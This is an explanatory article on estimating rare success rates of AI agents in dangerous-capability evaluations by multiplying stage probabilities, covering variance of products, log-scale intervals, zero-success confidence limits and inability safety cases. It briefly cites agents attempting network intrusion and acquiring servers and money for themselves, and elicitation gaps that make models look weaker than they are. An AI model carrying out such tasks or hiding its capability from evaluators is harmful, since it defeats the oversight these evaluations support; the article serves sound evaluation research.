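# Error propagation and confidence intervals for products of estimated stage probabilities

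## Why a small success rate is estimated as a product of stages

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that prompts it repeatedly and lets it act on a computer, for example by running commands or browsing the web. Before a new model goes into use, its developer or a government institute may test whether an agent built on it can carry out a dangerous task, such as breaking into a company's network or acquiring servers and money for itself. Often the agent fails every time. Evaluators then need to know how rare success is, because an agent that succeeds once in ten thousand tries can still do harm if many people run it many times. They can estimate such a small probability by splitting the task into ordered stages, measuring how often the agent passes each one, and multiplying the rates. Each measured rate has sampling error, and the resulting error in the product limits what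 evaluators can claim about the agent.

### The cost of testing the whole task

The simple alternative is to count how often the agent finishes in end-to-end runs, where it starts at the beginning of the task and gets no help. If the agent's true chance of finishing is p, it fails ten runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^10, which falls to 2.5% when p is about 31%. After ten failures in a row, an evaluator can therefore rule out only success rates above about 31%, at the 97.5% confidence level. After n failures in a row the limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), so lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 36,900 failures.

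Estimating the rate takes at least as many runs as bounding it. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that an evaluator should expect to make about 1/p runs before seeing a success. A usable estimate needs a multiple of that. Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock (2021), in *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time*, give the variance of the fraction observed over N runs, divided by the square of the true value, as roughly 1/(Np). At p = 1/10,000, a standard error of one third of the true value would take about 90,000 runs.

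Current evaluations use far fewer runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes around ten per model on its hardest simulations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this Anthropic model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. At that budget, 36,900 runs would use up to 3.7 trillion tokens. The cost can be roughly gauged from other long tasks. *FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark that replays world events to agents, cost about $50 per run with one inexpensive model and $150 with another. At those rates, 36,900 runs would cost between $1.8 million and $5.5 million for one task and one version of one agent. Developers also test often, and *EarlyEval* (2026) describes dozens of benchmark passes in a single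 development cycle.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that ethics can rule out an end-to-end test, regardless of budget. For example, researchers cannot let an amateur try to build a bioweapon with an AI system to find out whether it is possible.

### The milestone method

In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way around the problem in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Their milestone method begins with a list of stages, or milestones, that lead in order to the finished task. For a task in which the agent sets up a Bitcoin wallet, the stages were downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address. The evaluator then builds a prepared start for each stage, a state in which everything looks as if the agent had already passed the earlier ones. The agent runs from each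 prepared start a few times, ten in the DeepMind study, and the evaluator records how often it passes that stage. Multiplying the observed fractions gives what statisticians call the plug-in estimate of the full-task success probability. (Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian version of this calculation; Højmark and colleagues describe the plain product as its simplified form.)

Estimating the stages separately helps because each stage's success rate is much larger than their product. Suppose a task has four stages and the agent passes each one time in ten, and so completes the whole task once in 10,000 attempts. Forty end-to-end runs would almost certainly all fail, and only about four would get past the first stage, so the runs would give almost no information about the third and fourth. With forty stage runs, ten from each prepared start, each stage would have a 65% chance of at least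 one success. These runs are also shorter, because each covers only part of the task. This comparison leaves out the work of building the prepared starts, which can be considerable.

Kahn and Harris described this idea in 1951, crediting John von Neumann, as a way to estimate how many particles get through a nuclear shield. Their technique, now known as multilevel splitting, copies the simulated particles that reach a certain depth and follows the copies onward, so that there are always enough to measure the next step. Hodgson and colleagues show that the product of the estimated stage probabilities is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true probability. The copies start from states that particles actually reached, whereas a prepared start written by a human expert does not come from an agent's own run.

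### When the product equals the full-task success probability

The multiplication rests on the chain rule of probability. Write S1, S2, …, Sk for the events that the agent passes stages 1 to k. Then

P(S1 and S2 and … and Sk) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × … × P(Sk | S1, …, Sk−1),

where the bar means "given that". This is an identity. It does not require the stages to be independent of each other, because each factor already takes account of what came before. The factors are the stage success rates.

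The identity gives the probability of passing all the listed stages in the listed order. This equals the full-task success probability, the chance that one unaided attempt completes the whole task, only if every stage is necessary and the order is fixed. If an agent can skip a stage or take a different route, the product leaves out some successful attempts and is too low. This error is dangerous for a safety claim because it makes the agent look less capable than it is. Højmark and colleagues give the examples of a crossword, which people fill in in any order, and a large codebase in which several bugs could sensibly be tackled first. The order was also flexible in one of the DeepMind tasks, "Build product", where an agent could install a piece of web software before signing up for an online service, although the list had the two the other way round.

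The remaining condition concerns the states from which the agent starts, because P(S2 | S1) is an average over the states the agent reaches by passing stage 1, weighted by how often it reaches each. Suppose an agent passes stage 1 in 20% of attempts. Half of those successes leave a tidy working directory, from which it passes stage 2 80% of the time, and half leave a mess, from which it passes only 10% of the time. The correct stage 2 success rate is then 45%, and the agent completes the two-stage task in 9% of attempts. An evaluator who tests stage 2 only from a tidy prepared start will measure 80% and report 16% for the whole task, while one who prepares only a messy start will report 2%. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) notes that splitting requires a way to sample from the conditional distributions in the formula. Højmark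 and colleagues met this requirement in their experiments by starting each stage from a random choice among the agent's successful runs at the previous one, which works only if there are some successful runs.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case. Suppose a hidden factor, fixed at the start of each attempt, makes the agent pass every stage with probability r and fail every stage otherwise. If an evaluator tests each of two stages with fresh attempts, the agent passes each with probability r, and the product is r². But an agent that passes stage 1 is certain to pass stage 2, so it completes the task with probability r. If r is 10%, multiplying the two rates gives 1% instead of the correct 10%. The error arises because the evaluator measured the average success rate at stage 2, while the chain rule requires the rate given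 success at stage 1.

For an upper bound, it is enough that the agent does no better in the states it reaches by itself than from the prepared starts, which is a weaker condition than equality. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption. In their version, the condition must hold after every possible history of the attempt, which excludes the hidden factor just described. An evaluator cannot test the assumption with stage runs alone, so relying on it requires some other reason to believe it.

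### Estimates, limits and coverage

Even when all these conditions hold, each stage success rate must be estimated from a handful of runs. If the runs are independent and the agent passes each with the same probability θ, the number of successes in n runs follows the binomial distribution, so x successes occur with probability C(n, x) θ^x (1 − θ)^(n−x), where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x runs succeed. The observed fraction x/n is a point estimate of θ, a single best figure with no indication of how far off it may be. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the same point about pass rates in general.

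Two kinds of upper limit supply the missing information. An upper confidence limit at the 97.5% level comes from a procedure whose result falls below the true value in at most 2.5% of repetitions, whatever the true value is. For an upper credible limit, the evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they thought about θ before the runs, and updates it with the data. Under the updated distribution, θ lies below the limit with probability 97.5%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) remarks that people commonly read confidence intervals as if they were credible intervals. Evaluators can compare both kinds by their coverage, the share of repetitions in which the true value lies at or below the limit, or inside the interval.

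Credible and confidence limits can differ in coverage, as one stage with ten runs and no successes shows. The upper confidence limit is 30.8%, by the same calculation as for ten end-to-end runs. With a uniform prior, which treats all values of θ as equally plausible beforehand, the upper credible limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/11), or 28.5%. If the true rate is 30%, the agent will fail all ten runs in 2.8% of repetitions of the experiment, and in those the credible limit is below the true rate while the confidence limit is above it. With one or more successes, both limits are above 30%. At this true rate, the credible limit therefore has a coverage of 97.2%, slightly below the nominal 97.5%, and the confidence limit has a coverage of 100%. The credible limit has 97.5% coverage on average over the prior, whereas the confidence limit has at least 97.5% coverage at every value of θ.

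The standard error that most evaluators learn first is the square root of x/n × (1 − x/n) / n. It is no use here because it is zero when every run fails, which shrinks the interval to a point at zero. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) includes a case where the true probability of success is known. On one class of tool-use tasks, all 256 randomly scheduled runs failed, although the exact probability of success was 1 in 70, or 1.429%. The probability of 256 such failures is about 2.5%. Resampling the observed results gave an interval with no width, whereas the confidence-limit formula given earlier gives 1.431%, just above the true probability.

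### Why a claim of inability needs an upper limit

Developers use failed runs to argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to do harm. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) defined such an inability claim as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards", and wrote that developers at the time largely relied on such arguments. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes the usual structure. A red team works out how someone could cause a catastrophe with the system, designs proxy tasks that anyone following those plans would have to be able to do, and shows that the system fails them even after training to make it succeed.

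The last step is the claim that the probability of success is below some tolerable figure. A point estimate cannot support that claim, because ten attempts that all fail and 10,000 attempts that all fail both give an estimate of zero. The upper confidence limit is 31% for the first record and 0.037% for the second. If the tolerable figure is 1 in 1,000, only the second record is evidence for the claim.

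Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, deny that evaluations can give upper bounds on capability, arguing that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities until better supporting software raised the figure to 71% on a single attempt. More runs with the old software would only have given a tighter limit around 5%. Similarly, in AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview at first failed to complete a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower". AISI cautioned against reading too much into this, since the model had got stuck before it reached the industrial equipment that the simulation was about. A newer checkpoint of the same model then completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How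 fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

The objection is sound. A statistical limit applies only to one version of a model with one set of tools and one token budget. An evaluator who wants to say more must argue separately that nobody will get a much higher success rate from the model. But this argument about elicitation cannot replace the limit. If ten runs cannot exclude a success rate of 30% for the agent as tested, they cannot exclude it for a better-equipped one.

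### Three records to compare

Three small records serve to compare the methods by their numbers. Each has four stages with ten runs per stage.

| Record | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forty-failure record | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0 |
| Some-success record | 5/10 | 3/10 | 2/10 | 4/10 | 1.2% |
| Mixed record | 5/10 | 3/10 | 0/10 | 4/10 | 0 |

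In the DeepMind study, as Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues recount, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all forty unguided runs of a task named "Implement paper", ten at each of its four stages. Phuong and colleagues reported an upper credible limit below 1 in 2,700 on the probability that one complete attempt succeeds. An evaluator with only end-to-end runs would need nearly 10,000 consecutive failures to get a limit that low. Forty shorter runs contain less information than that, so the low limit also depends on the assumption that the agent must pass four separate stages, each with its own success rate.

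The other two records are invented and differ only in the third stage. The some-success record has a plug-in estimate of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.2%, or about one success in 83 attempts. The mixed record has an estimate of zero because all ten runs at the third stage failed. One success among those ten would have raised the estimate to 0.6%.

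## How sampling noise compounds when stage estimates are multiplied

The some-success record gives a plug-in estimate of 1.2%. One more success at the third stage would have made it 1.8%, and one fewer 0.6%. The other three counts also vary by chance, so an evaluator who repeated the same forty runs could easily get an estimate several times larger or smaller. If the estimates at different stages are independent, we can calculate the size of this error with simple algebra.

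### The variance of a product

Let pᵢ be the true success rate of stage i, nᵢ the number of runs there, and fᵢ the fraction of them that succeed. Over many repetitions, fᵢ has mean pᵢ and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ. The mean of a squared quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so fᵢ² has mean pᵢ² + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ. For independent quantities, the mean of a product is the product of the means. The plug-in estimate F = f₁f₂…fₖ therefore has mean p = p₁p₂…pₖ, and subtracting p² from the mean of F² gives its variance:

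Var(F) = ∏ [pᵢ² + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ] − ∏ pᵢ².

This is the binomial case of a formula that Goodman (1961), in *A Note on the Exact Variance of Products*, gives for any number of independent factors. It becomes simpler after division by p². Write aᵢ = (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ for the odds against passing stage i, so that a stage with a 20% success rate has odds of 4. Then

Var(F)/p² = ∏ (1 + aᵢ/nᵢ) − 1.

The square root of the left side is the relative error of the estimate, its standard error as a share of the true value. Each aᵢ/nᵢ is the squared relative error of a single stage. Multiplying out the brackets gives the sum of these terms, plus the products of every two of them, every three, and so on. If all the terms are small, the products hardly matter, which leaves the first-order version:

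Var(F)/p² ≈ a₁/n₁ + a₂/n₂ + … + aₖ/nₖ.

To first order, the squared relative error of the product is the sum of the stages' squared relative errors. This approximation discards the products of those squared errors, which are all positive, so it is too small whenever two or more stages have some error. Goodman pointed this out for two factors in an earlier paper, and *Note on the Moments of Random Variables Product* (Kornacki, 2017) extends it to any number.

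For the some-success record, with the observed fractions standing in for the unknown rates, the terms are as follows.

| Stage | Successes | Odds against passing | Squared relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/10 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 3/10 | 2.33 | 0.233 |
| 3 | 2/10 | 4.00 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 4/10 | 1.50 | 0.150 |

The last column sums to 0.883, and its square root gives a relative error of 0.94. The exact formula gives 1.100 × 1.233 × 1.400 × 1.150 − 1 = 1.184, or a relative error of 1.09, so the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points on an estimate of 1.2%. The third stage contributes 45% of the first-order sum. Errors at different stages partly cancel because an overestimate at one stage often offsets an underestimate at another. If all the errors went in the same direction, the four relative errors would add up to 1.82.

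Even the exact formula gives only an estimate here, because the true rates are unknown. If they happened to equal the observed fractions, an evaluator who repeated the experiment and put each new set of fractions into the formula would overstate the variance by 44% on average. Goodman supplies an unbiased estimator of the variance. Adapted to averages of nᵢ runs, it is

∏ fᵢ² − ∏ [fᵢ² − fᵢ(1 − fᵢ)/(nᵢ − 1)],

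which for this record corresponds to a relative error of 0.83. With ten runs per stage, then, reasonable calculations of the relative error range from 0.83 to 1.09.

### Skew and the log scale

The textbook 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With the first-order standard error, it runs from −1.0% to 3.4%. A negative probability is impossible, but an evaluator could cut the interval off at zero. The upper end is a worse problem for a safety claim because it is often too low.

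The symmetric interval is unreliable because the distribution of the product estimate is skewed. Suppose the true rates are 50%, 30%, 20% and 40%, and each stage is attempted ten times. Then about 62% of repetitions give an estimate below the true 1.2%, including 14% in which some stage has no successes and the estimate is zero. A minority of large overestimates brings the average back up to 1.2%. The calculated standard error also shrinks with the estimate, so an unlucky record looks more precise than it is. For example, a record with one success fewer than expected at every stage (4, 2, 1 and 3) gives a plug-in estimate of 0.24% and a symmetric interval that ends at 0.85%. The evaluator would wrongly report that the agent succeeds less than once in 100 attempts.

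Taking logarithms deals with most of this. The logarithm of F is the sum of the logarithms of the fractions, and because these are several independent terms, ln F tends to have a more symmetric distribution than F. A small relative error in fᵢ changes ln fᵢ by about the same amount, so ln fᵢ has a variance of about aᵢ/nᵢ, and the variance of ln F is about the first-order sum already calculated. If s is the standard deviation of ln F, the 95% interval on the log scale runs from ln F − 1.96s to ln F + 1.96s. Exponentiating the endpoints gives an interval for the product from F/e^(1.96s) to F × e^(1.96s).

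For the some-success record, s is 0.94 and the factor is 6.3, so the interval runs from about 0.2% to 7.6%, a 40-fold range. The unlucky record has a larger s of 1.30, and its interval runs from 0.02% to 3.1%, which includes the true value. A low count widens the interval on the log scale.

This interval is still an approximation. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017), which examines the same kind of calculation in structural engineering, points out that such intervals are exact only for linear functions of normally distributed variables. The logarithm is far from linear at two successes in ten, where one more success raises ln fᵢ by 0.41 and one fewer lowers it by 0.69. At zero successes, ln fᵢ is undefined and the odds aᵢ are infinite, so the mixed record has no interval of this kind.

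### The comparison with end-to-end runs

An end-to-end test is the special case of a single stage. With N runs, its squared relative error is (1/p − 1)/N, which is large when success is rare. At the rates in the some-success record, a log-scale interval that reaches a factor of two either side of the estimate requires about 71 runs at each of the four stages, or about 660 runs if the test is end-to-end. If the stages are equally long, the stage runs together use as much computation as 71 end-to-end runs.

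Højmark and colleagues checked the advantage by simulating a task with two stages, each with a success rate of 1 in 20, so that the agent completes the whole task once in 400 attempts. They compared 100 runs at each stage with 100 end-to-end runs and repeated both experiments ten million times. The stage estimates had a variance 9.5 times lower. The formulas allow a check:

| | Squared relative error | Advantage over end-to-end |
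|---|---|---|
| 100 end-to-end runs | 399/100 = 3.99 | 1 |
| Stages, first-order formula | 19/100 + 19/100 = 0.38 | 10.5 |
| Stages, exact formula | 1.19² − 1 = 0.416 | 9.6 |

The simulation agrees with the exact formula to within about 1%, while the first-order formula overstates the method's advantage by about a tenth. The comparison counts two half-length runs as one full run. If each stage run took as much effort as an end-to-end run, the method should be compared with 200 end-to-end runs, and its advantage would fall to 4.8.

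In an appendix, Højmark and colleagues set out to prove that stages never increase the variance when each gets as many runs as the end-to-end test. They take the first-order expression as the variance of a product of independent variables. The claim then reduces to

Σ (1/pᵢ − 1) ≤ 1/p − 1,

a generalised form of Bernoulli's inequality. Since the first-order expression understates the variance of the stage estimate, the proof as written leaves a gap, but it can be closed. In terms of the odds, 1/pᵢ = 1 + aᵢ, so the exact claim is

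∏ (1 + aᵢ/N) − 1 ≤ [∏ (1 + aᵢ) − 1]/N.

Multiplying out both sides gives terms in which a product of m different odds is divided by N^m on the left and by N on the right. Because no odds are negative and N^m is at least N, each term on the left is at most its counterpart on the right, so the inequality holds exactly. The two sides are equal only if N is 1 or the agent is certain to pass all the stages but one.

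The guarantee depends on giving every stage the full N runs. Suppose an agent passes each stage of an easy two-stage task 90% of the time, and a stage run takes as long as an end-to-end run. In the same total time, the evaluator can do 100 end-to-end runs, with a squared relative error of 0.0023, or 50 runs of each stage, with a larger error of 0.0044. Splitting the task into stages improves the estimate when success is rare or when stage runs are much shorter than full ones.

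### Sharing runs among the stages

The table for the some-success record suggests moving runs from the first stage to the third, where the relative error is largest. To find the best division, let a run at stage i cost tᵢ, in tokens or money, and let the budget be T. The evaluator wants to minimise Σ aᵢ/nᵢ subject to Σ tᵢnᵢ = T. At the optimum, an extra unit of money must reduce the error equally at every stage, since otherwise it would pay to move some. One more run at stage i reduces the sum by about aᵢ/nᵢ², so a unit of money spent there reduces it by aᵢ/(tᵢnᵢ²). Setting this equal across stages gives

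nᵢ proportional to √(aᵢ/tᵢ).

All else equal, a stage with four times the odds against passing should get twice as many runs, and a stage whose runs each use four times as much of the budget should get half as many.

If all runs use the same resources, the square roots for the four stages are 1, 1.53, 2 and 1.22. Dividing 40 runs in these proportions gives the stages 7, 11, 14 and 8 runs. The relative error falls only from 0.94 to 0.91 by the first-order formula and from 1.09 to 1.06 by the exact one, which hardly justifies the effort. If third-stage runs used four times the resources of the others, the third stage should get only as many runs as the first.

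Equal division of runs among k stages is a sensible default because its first-order variance is at most k times the minimum. With N runs of equal cost, equal division gives a variance of kΣaᵢ/N, and the best division gives (Σ√aᵢ)²/N. The bound holds because the square of a sum of positive numbers is at least the sum of their squares. The ratio of the two variances approaches k when one stage is far harder than the rest, and this is when an evaluator gains most from moving runs to that stage.

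Evaluators have to estimate each stage's success probability from a few pilot runs. If they also count those runs in the final estimate, the number of runs at a stage depends on earlier results there, and the formulas no longer hold exactly. If every pilot run fails, evaluators cannot tell hard stages from easy ones. For a test in which every run is expected to fail, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that dividing the runs equally is best in the limit of very rare success, at least among the stages that the agent is unlikely to pass within its allotted attempts.

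The evaluator may also have some choice over where one stage ends and the next begins. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) notes that, for a given number of stages with independent estimates, the variance is lowest when all the success rates are equal. Real milestones cannot be moved freely, but an evaluator can sometimes split the hardest stage. If the agent reached a natural halfway point in the third stage 45% of the time, and completed the stage from there 45% of the time, ten runs on each half would cut that stage's contribution from 0.40 to 0.24.

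If each run takes the same resources, adding stages reduces the total required only up to a point. For a task with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 and equally hard stages, the first-order formula gives a relative error of one half with a total of about 40,000 runs for one stage, 1,600 for two, 580 for four, 520 for six and 550 for eight. Most of the reduction comes from the first few divisions.

### Starting later stages from the agent's own successes

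The analysis so far assumes that the stage estimates are independent. This holds when human experts write the starts beforehand, but not when the starts come from the agent's own successes at the previous stage, as in the experiments of Højmark and colleagues.

If the few runs that pass stage 1 happen to end in unusually bad states, all the runs at stage 2 start at a disadvantage, and possibly those at stage 3 as well. The product of the stage estimates is still unbiased. Suppose x of N runs pass stage 1, and let h be the chance of passing stage 2 from a given state. Given the first-stage results, the expected fraction passing stage 2 is the average of h over the x saved states. Multiplying by x/N cancels the x and leaves the sum of h over the saved states, divided by N. Averaged over repetitions of the whole procedure, this equals the probability of passing both stages. *Limit Theorems for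 the Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (Cérou, LeGland and colleagues, 2005) states the result for any number of stages, with the estimate set to zero if every run at some stage fails.

This result depends on the stages being fixed in advance. In subset simulation, an engineering method that chooses its intermediate thresholds from the samples, the product has a bias of order 1/N, which *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) treats as negligible compared with the random error. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a version of multilevel splitting that works on a language model's internal activations. This version produced fewer estimates of zero than the methods it was compared with.

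The price of reusing the agent's own successes is extra variance. For large N, the limit theorem of Cérou and colleagues gives

N × Var(F)/p² ≈ Σ (aᵢ + vᵢ/pᵢ).

The first part is the first-order sum. In the second, vᵢ measures how much the agent's chance of finishing the task varies across the states reached after stage i. It is the variance of that chance divided by its squared mean. Nothing is left to finish after the last stage, so vₖ is zero. Cérou and Guyader describe the first part as a lower bound, because the inherited noise can only add to it and is zero if each new start is independent of the last.

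The earlier example of tidy and messy directories shows how large the addition can be. The success rate at stage 1 was 20%, and the chance at stage 2 was then 80% or 10%, equally often. Its mean is 45% and its standard deviation 35 percentage points, so v₁ is (0.35/0.45)², or 0.60. The formula gives

- 4 + 1.22 = 5.2 without inherited noise;
- 5.2 + 0.60/0.20 = 8.2 with it.

At 100 runs per stage, the relative error rises from 23% to 29%, compared with 32% for 100 end-to-end runs, so most of the advantage of splitting is lost. The error rises because only about 20 of the first 100 runs succeed, and the share of tidy directories among 20 successes varies a good deal. Running stage 2 more times from the same 20 states cannot correct an unrepresentative share.

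In the extreme case, the state left by stage 1 completely determines the outcome of stage 2. Suppose 45% of the saved states always lead to success and the rest always lead to failure. The sum is then 11.3, compared with 10.1 for end-to-end runs, so splitting increases the variance. The inequality proved earlier does not apply here because it requires independent estimates.

Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem with "agent script", a task in which the agent modifies a program, runs it, and modifies it again based on the output. Only seven of 100 runs passed the first stage, and all seven solutions looked poor. When second-stage runs started from those seven, the estimate for the whole task was 0.1%, with an upper credible limit of 0.3%. The agent succeeded once in 100 end-to-end attempts. When the researchers reran the second stage from a human-written solution, the estimate rose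 to 4.3%. One end-to-end success is weak evidence about the true rate, but the 0.3% limit was too tight regardless, because its formula treats 100 runs from seven starts as 100 independent tests.

An evaluator can reduce the noise by spreading the runs evenly over the saved states instead of drawing them at random. *Genetic Genealogical Models in Rare Event Analysis* (Cérou, Del Moral and colleagues, 2006) describes a related scheme for simulated particles, in which every successful trajectory continues from where it is and only the failed ones get new starts. But the main remedy is to get more successes at the early stages. The allocation rule should therefore use aᵢ + vᵢ/pᵢ in place of aᵢ, which moves runs towards stages that leave the agent in very unequal states. In the directory example, this raises the ratio of first-stage to second-stage runs from 1.8 to 2.4.

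### Low variance and bias

Using a single human-written start for each later stage removes the inherited noise and makes the estimates independent again. But in the directory example, an evaluator who prepares only a messy start can expect an estimate of about 2% when the true rate is 9%. With 100 runs per stage, the log-scale interval around 2% is 1.0% to 4.1%.

The variance formulas don't reveal the mistake because they measure only how far the estimate scatters around its own average. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, which is the gap between that average and the true value, and more runs shrink only the variance. With 1,000 runs per stage from the messy directory, the interval narrows to between 1.6% and 2.5%, which makes the evaluator even more confident in an estimate that is less than a quarter of the true value. More runs also don't correct the underestimate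 that arises when the agent can complete the task by a route that skips a stage, a problem that Højmark and colleagues also found in their experiments.

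## Stages with no observed successes

In the mixed record, the ten failures at the third stage make the plug-in estimate zero, whatever happened at the other three stages. The estimated standard error is also zero, because both products in the variance formula contain a factor of zero. Goodman's unbiased estimator of the variance is zero for the same reason. An evaluator who applied the formulas without further thought would therefore report a success rate of 0% with no uncertainty. Such records are common, and even an agent that passes a stage 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten runs.

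### Why resampling does not help

Statisticians often use the bootstrap when formulas fail. They draw new samples from the observed results, with replacement, recompute the estimate each time, and measure error by the spread of the estimates. If the observed results are ten failures, every new sample is also ten failures, so the estimate never varies. In the mixed record, the resampled fractions vary at stages 1, 2 and 4, but every product is still zero.

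Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard (2021) compared 55 intervals in *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* and found the simple bootstraps about as biased as the textbook interval. If the true success rate at a stage is 1%, ten runs will all fail about 90% of the time, and both limits of these intervals will then be zero.

Engineers have the same problem with components that pass every test. In *Lower System Reliability Bounds from Binary Failure Data Using Bootstrapping* (2006), Leemis points out that the bootstrap treats two passes out of two the same as 100 out of 100. He simulated a system of three components, tested 23, 28 and 84 times, and used the bootstrap to compute 95% lower confidence limits on the system's reliability. When each component worked 99% of the time, the limits were correct in only 74% of repetitions.

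### The exact limit

The upper confidence limit used so far for n failures in a row is the zero-success case of an interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, usually called exact. If the evaluator accepts being wrong in a share α of repetitions, the limit is

θ = 1 − α^(1/n).

Critics usually say the exact interval is too wide. Ten runs can produce only eleven different success counts, so no fixed rule can have exactly 97.5% coverage at every true rate, and the exact rule has coverage of at least 97.5%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, which inverts a normal approximation, or a credible interval with a uniform prior. Gillibert and colleagues generally prefer the "mid-P" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. The table gives the upper ends of these 95% intervals after ten failures.

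| Method | Upper limit | Chance of ten failures if the true rate equals the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 30.8% | 2.5% |
| Uniform prior | 28.5% | 3.5% |
| Wilson | 27.8% | 3.9% |
| Mid-P | 25.9% | 5.0% |

The shorter intervals do well on average over many true rates. Bowyer and colleagues, for example, drew the true rate uniformly between 0 and 1 in their basic simulation. A safety claim needs a guarantee at the agent's actual rate, which is unknown. Gillibert and colleagues allow that the exact interval may be better for comparing an observed proportion with a theoretical one under controlled conditions. An inability claim is close to that case because it compares a success rate with a fixed tolerable figure.

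### The rule of three

At the 95% level, the exact limit is close to 3/n, because taking logarithms of (1 − θ)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − θ) = −2.996, and ln(1 − θ) is about −θ for small θ. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, trace this "rule of three" to Louis in 1981 and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. The rule became popular in medicine, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for series of more than 30 patients.

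The 3/n rule is a rough approximation when there are few runs. After ten failures it gives an upper limit of 30%, while the exact 95% limit is 25.9%; after 30 failures the figures are 10% and 9.5%. The rule always overestimates the limit, so its error is on the cautious side. Using it at the wrong confidence level is a more likely mistake, since the 97.5% limit is about 3.7/n.

Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, object that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such limits. For the forty-failure record, multiplying four limits of 30% gives 0.81%, but if the agent completed the task that often, forty failures would occur less than once in a million repetitions. A limit on the product therefore needs a joint calculation over all the stages.

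They also suggest 2/(5n) as a best guess to report alongside the worst case. In one of their examples, a hospital changes its treatment of sepsis, where the risk of an avoidable death had been 1%, and then sees no such death in 50 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 6%. Their formula gives 0.8%, which they read as a sign of improvement. But if the risk were still 1%, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such death in 50 patients, so the record is hardly evidence of improvement. For an evaluator checking whether a risk is below a tolerable level, the 6% limit is the better summary.

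Winkler and colleagues add that a high estimate isn't always the cautious one. A newborn tested positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme that had produced no false positives in about 13,000 tests. The baby's chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate, but 5.3% using their own best estimate of that rate. This problem doesn't arise in a product of stage rates, because raising any factor can only raise the result. It can arise when evaluators compare two models, because a deliberately high estimate for the old model makes the new model's advance look smaller.

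### Adding imaginary runs

An older remedy is to add a little to the counts before dividing. Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, adds one success and one failure, which gives the estimate (x + 1)/(n + 2). The estimate (x + 1/2)/(n + 1) adds half of each and comes from a prior that Harold Jeffreys proposed in the 1940s.

Laplace's rule and Jeffreys's rule both give the average of an updated beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. If the prior is Beta(*a*, *b*), the updated average after *x* successes in *n* runs is (*x* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*). Winkler and colleagues explain that this prior is equivalent to having already seen *a* successes in *a* + *b* runs. Setting *a* and *b* to 1 gives Laplace's rule, and setting both to 1/2 gives Jeffreys's. Setting both to 0 gives *x*/*n*, the observed fraction of successes. Højmark and colleagues note that the plain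 product of these fractions matches the DeepMind study's mean estimate when *a* and *b* are 0.

The choice of correction hardly matters when a stage has a few successes, but when it has none, the added counts determine the result. The table compares the corrections for ten failed runs. For the mixed record, it corrects only the failed stage.

| Estimate for a failed stage | Failed stage | Mixed record | Forty-failure record |
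|---|---|---|---|
| x/n | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (x + 1)/(n + 2) | 8.3% | 0.50% | 1 in 20,736 |
| (x + 1/2)/(n + 1) | 4.5% | 0.27% | 1 in 234,256 |
| 2/(5n) | 4.0% | 0.24% | 1 in 390,625 |

Applying the first two corrections to all four stages of the mixed record changes the results only slightly, to 0.58% and 0.30%. In the forty-failure record, the Laplace and Jeffreys estimates differ by a factor of 1.83 at each of the four stages, so their products differ by a factor of 11. This gap grows with more failures, reaching a factor of 15 at 100 failures per stage and approaching 16 as the number of runs increases.

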